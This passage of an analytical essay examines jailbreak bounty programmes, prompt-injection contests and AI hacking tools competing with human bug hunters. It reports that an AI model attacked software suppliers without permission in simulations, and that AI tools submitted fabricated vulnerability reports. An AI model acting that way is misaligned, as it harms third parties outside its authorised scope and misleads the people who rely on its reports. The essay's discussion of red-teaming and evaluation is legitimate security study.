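Prins agrees, and his answer in the webinar with Tang was to divide the work between their companies. HackerOne's testers look for new attacks, and Haize Labs' software turns the attacks they find into tests that a customer can rerun whenever its system changes. Snap did much the same when it added prompts from its exercise to the dataset it uses to check its models. But HackerOne's summary gives no figures on how many flaws the combination finds, or how many either company would find alone.

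Microsoft's experience supports the hybrid approach. Its red team had too many products to test by hand, so it built a tool that writes variations of an attack, sends them and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models could reliably score simple things such as hate speech, but were less dependable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team had to ask specialists. They also think only people can judge how a chatbot's reply would feel to someone in distress. Sprague (2026) adds in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that bug hunters who use the same AI models will all have the same blind spots.

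Accepting the hybrid does mean accepting much of the critics' argument, though. Arbisser expects Snap to rely more on automation and existing datasets as particular harms become less novel. If she is right, human testers will gradually lose each kind of work they do well, and demand for them will depend on new kinds of harm appearing. New kinds seem fairly likely, since companies are now giving AI agents access to email, browsers and payments.

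### How independent the evidence is

HackerOne sells this testing and published two of the three sets of results above. Snap isn't neutral either, since it has been a customer for more than ten years and has paid over $1 million in bounties, according to HackerOne. Anthropic has reasons to advertise strong filters, but it gains little by announcing that four entrants beat them, so that part of its account deserves more trust.

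In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), based on a paper of the same name, MIT doctoral student Shayne Longpre praises companies' internal teams but doubts that they can cover systems with around a billion users and dozens of languages. Outsiders include doctors, lawyers and speakers of languages that nobody on the team knows. Cohen and Sherrets say that HackerOne staff were among the paper's co-authors, so Longpre's view isn't entirely independent of the company.

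The language argument is also weaker than it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch after the models had received safety training only in English, and found that the safeguards carried over surprisingly well. They caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data. Those are probably the languages an internal team is least able to check.

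Longpre divides testers into a company's own staff, outsiders it invites, and members of the public who report whatever they find. He wants all three, and values the public most for its independence. Hackers in a private HackerOne engagement are invited outsiders, because the customer chooses the target, approves the rules and pays. They can bring new skills and perspectives, but they lack the independence of a journalist or academic who examines a system uninvited.

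### Safety bounties at the leading labs in 2026

The labs have accepted Prins's case for paying hackers more readily than his case for making the testing public. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private campaigns. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions on biological dangers with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre wants reports of a universal jailbreak to reach every developer whose models it might affect, and this secrecy could make that harder.

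Anthropic has run similar invitation-only programmes with HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 (Anthropic) and up to $25,000 in May 2025, when it let testers attack filters it hadn't yet released (Anthropic (2025)). It now also takes reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne.

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen, but rewards for software flaws can still be higher. In November OpenAI raised its top payment for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000 including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company runs that bounty alongside its Defense Factory, where engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws in its software and test the repairs.

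Public contests continue elsewhere. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the leading labs, launched a $300,000 prompt-injection contest in October 2026 with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, has seen the work change since the first contest in 2024, when clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day and the top performer was a Melbourne lawyer.

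That lawyer is the sort of newcomer Prins had in mind. But attacking an AI agent now means setting up web pages, tools and test environments, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to help, although newcomers lose some of their fresh perspective as they become competent.

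## Whether AI hacking tools will replace human hackers

Prins expects AI tools to take over the routine parts of finding software flaws and leave the parts that need imagination to people. He first argued this in February 2025, when the tools were much weaker.

### The four rules

In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins opened HackerOne to hackbots, with conditions. A bot must follow HackerOne's code of conduct and the policy of each programme it tests. It may not run fully autonomously, so a human expert must confirm each flaw before submitting it. The bot's operator is responsible for what it does, and earns the same bounty as someone who found the flaw by hand.

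Suppose a hackbot tests the cinema chain overnight and flags forty possible flaws. In the morning its operator discards those on the bank's payment systems, which are out of scope. She repeats the bot's steps for the rest, drops the ones that don't work, and considers what a thief could do with the ones that do. She submits what is left, and triage staff check it again. The operator therefore spends time on the bot's mistakes before the customer has to.

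Prins wrote that hackbots must not be fully autonomous "yet", which suggests he expected to relax that rule. He was firmer that they were "absolutely not" replacing researchers. He argued that they could scan vast amounts of code but lacked the creativity, critical thinking and grasp of context needed to exploit a flaw from end to end. He also warned customers against relying on "a single silver bot" for their security, because different testers find different flaws.

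The warning about relying on one bot could apply even to an excellent bot. The argument about creativity depends on how good the tools are, and Prins's post already contained some evidence against it. The makers of XBOW, an AI penetration tester, told HackerOne that it had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, including 20 critical findings.

### XBOW and invented flaws

By mid-2025 XBOW had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. It had reported 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. In his review that summer, Prins singled out its validators, which check a suspected flaw before anyone reports it. He saw them as a possible remedy for the growing problem of reports about flaws that an AI had made up. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a report so vivid that the security company's engineers spent part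 of a weekend trying to reproduce the flaw before they found that the whole report was fabricated.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the NYU professor who leads XBOW, credits its success to deterministic validation, which means checking results with fixed tests instead of asking a language model to judge them. If a bot reports that it can make the cinema's website run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser, a validator can open the page in a real browser and see whether the script runs. If it doesn't, the validator rejects the report, even if the write-up is convincing.

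Using a second model to check the suspected flaws works less well than the browser test, because few of them are real. Suppose a bot flags 1,000 possible flaws, of which 20 are real. A model that accepts 95% of the real ones and 10% of the others will pass 19 real flaws and 98 false ones. The browser test may miss a few real flaws, but it should pass almost no false ones. The second model may also repeat the bot's mistakes, since, as Sprague points out, models tend to approve their own work.

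Fixed tests work only when success is easy to define. A program can confirm that changing a digit in the cinema's web address brings up another ticket, but somebody has to know that the ticket was meant to be private.

Prins advised programme owners to invest in validation and suggested HackerOne's own product, Hai Insight Agent. Hai runs on a language model, Claude, and has cut the time to validate a report from 20 minutes to five, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*. The faster analysis is useful but isn't a fixed test, though the two can be combined. tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, a July 2026 newsletter, describes how researcher Andy Gill uses Claude to hunt for flaws but throws out any finding without a working attack he can reproduce on a clean machine. His system has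 found two flaws in the standard library of Go, a widely used programming language.

Prins also advised programmes that restrict automated testing to consider judging reports by their quality instead. He said they should keep their price lists up to date as bots get better at finding low- and medium-severity flaws.

### Who finds the serious flaws

When HackerOne split its leaderboard later in 2025, Prins said in HackerOne's interview that hackbots did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact ones. But his examples of predictable flaws include remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's server and is often among the most serious flaws. Flaws that are easy for a machine to recognise can therefore also be high-impact.

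Comparing individuals with AI-powered collectives also doesn't separate human work from AI work. Prins allowed that the human insight behind serious findings "might be augmented by AI", and it often was. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 70% of researchers used AI tools in their work. Earlier surveys had asked the stricter question of whether AI was an essential part of their work, and 14% said it was in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The jump to 70% therefore partly reflects the change of question.

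The trend also appears outside HackerOne. Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for WordPress flaws, reports in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that the share of submissions involving AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following April. Researchers reported their own AI use, so some may not have disclosed it.

HackerOne's 2025 annual report also counted 560 valid reports from autonomous hackbots, a validity rate of 49%, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans*. That implies roughly 1,140 submissions, about 580 of them invalid, even though Prins's rules required a human expert to confirm each one. Either many operators skipped the check or did it badly, or HackerOne counts duplicate reports of real vulnerabilities as invalid.

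Still, the hackbots' 49% validity rate compares well with ordinary bounty submissions. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since 2017, or 19%, though its products and rules differ from those the hackbots were testing. A validity rate measures how often reports are right, not how deep the flaws are, so the 49% doesn't support HackerOne's inference that bots excel at surface-level flaws while people find deeper ones.

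### What AI could do by late 2026

In the spring of 2026, Sprague said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that models could now build working attacks that chain several vulnerabilities together. By July she was writing that the most advanced models did this on their own. So Prins's employer had abandoned his claim that bots couldn't exploit a flaw from end to end.

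The best test of that claim came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The British institute spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. This looks a lot like the creativity and critical thinking that Prins said hackbots lacked.

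The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. But Prins's claim was about ability, so turning off the safeguards doesn't weaken the evidence against it. The head start is a better objection, though it seems unlikely to explain all 12 successes.

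Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that slightly older model on real software and hardware, where it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite". That limit may not last. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Doubling every 4.7 months would have made the tasks models could complete roughly 25 times longer between Prins's first hackbot post and the December test.

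Better tools also make his rules on scope and accountability more important. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the target's software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. On a real bounty programme, the operator would be accountable for such attacks.

### Whether variety requires people

Prins's warning about relying on a single bot has held up better. The December test measured whether a model could find one way into a network, which is all an attacker needs. A defender wants to find them all, and a tool that is very good at finding some may keep missing the rest.

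Suppose a tool finds 80% of a company's security flaws but misses the same 20% every time, even if it is run ten times. Ten weaker testers who each have an independent 20% chance of finding any given flaw would together find about 89%. In the leaderboard interview, Prins compared betting on one hackbot to hiring one penetration tester and "calling it done".

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the researchers are independent. Sprague told McKinsey that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, the most advanced available. If they mostly use the same few, her warning about shared blind spots applies to them too, and thousands of researchers may offer much less variety than their number suggests. Measuring how much their findings overlap with those of the leading models would help settle the question, but HackerOne hasn't published such a measurement.

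The testers also don't have to be human. Prins said that every researcher, "human or bot", brings a unique approach. Ten bots built on different models might provide enough variety, and HackerOne could still run the marketplace where they compete. His argument therefore supports bug bounties more strongly than it supports the need for human hackers.

To defend its use of human hackers, HackerOne has to show that they can do something AI tools can't. Sprague told Zorz in November 2026 that AI is less reliable on flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of researchers named these business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs. Sprague wouldn't say how long the human advantage would last.

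Part of human hackers' work is already shrinking. PortSwigger (2025), which makes testing tools, listed broken access controls, like the one on the cinema's ticket page, among the flaws where human skill remained essential. But Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, HackerOne's rival, told Sophos that hackers now find one such flaw and use AI to look for others like it across a customer's systems. Flaws that once took years to clear out of a programme can surface within days. In Skelton's account, people still find the first flaw, but finding the rest no longer gives them years of work.

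Sprague's main evidence that AI isn't displacing people is that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, about 26% more than a year earlier. But she also told McKinsey that reports had risen 76% in a year while the share that proved valid held steady. If both figures cover roughly the same period, the average payment per valid report fell by about 28%. The $47 million also includes bounties won by the operators of hackbots, so it can't show how much was paid for human skill.

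Only 12% of researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey thought AI would replace humans, according to PortSwigger. However, surveys of working researchers leave out people who have quit.

### More reports than companies can handle

Cohen, in her commentary on the 2026 executive order, wrote that submissions to HackerOne had risen 92% in a year and that the difficulty was now in checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier. Tony Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, says the surge began with the release of more advanced AI models in February.

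Not all customers agree with Sprague that quality held steady. Elastic, a software company with a HackerOne programme, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year. It says that AI-written reports increased hugely in the first half of 2026 and that the proportion of useful ones fell. Both accounts could be true, because Lee acknowledges that the surge hit public programmes harder than private ones, a difference that an average may not show. Some organisations cut back their programmes in response. The open-source project curl stopped paying bounties in January, and Splunk reports that Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one.

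HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme. Its AI agents process close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam and duplicates, and a person reviews a closed report if the researcher comments. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler cases. Prins's rule put a person between the bot and the programme, but there are now too many reports for people to do all the checking on the receiving side.

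The number of open valid reports rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, according to HackerOne (2026), although the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62. HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June. Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The two totals cover different software and periods, but bounty hunters are no longer the only large source of discoveries.

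Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security, thinks most organisations aren't ready for a bounty programme. She said so in Red Canary's June 2026 interview, *Mythos, AI paranoia and the bug bounty frontier*. HackerOne's backlog figures support her. In 2025, Prins encouraged programme owners to let hackbots test their systems. That is good advice for a company that fixes flaws promptly, but one with hundreds of known flaws still to fix would do better to spend the money fixing them.

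### Whose work trains the machines

In February 2026 some researchers worried that HackerOne would use their reports to train AI tools that would compete with them. HackerOne replied that it doesn't train generative AI models on researchers' submissions. The worry was reasonable, since Prins had written a year earlier that modern hackbots depend on "reinforcement learning from researcher feedback", a form of training. But he was describing hackbots in general, so the remark isn't evidence that HackerOne trained its own tools on anyone's reports. The company does use its historical data in other ways, such as to distinguish trusted researchers from new accounts that rely entirely on automated tools.

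The bug hunter Luke Stephens isn't worried about the platforms training on submissions, according to tl;dr sec, because hackers already compete with companies' internal AI, other hunters' automation and start-ups such as XBOW. He doesn't think bug bounties are finished, but he says payouts are falling because anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find bugs that used to take years of experience to find. He is more concerned that the cost of AI models, which runs to hundreds or thousands of dollars a month for top hunters, could shut out talented people.
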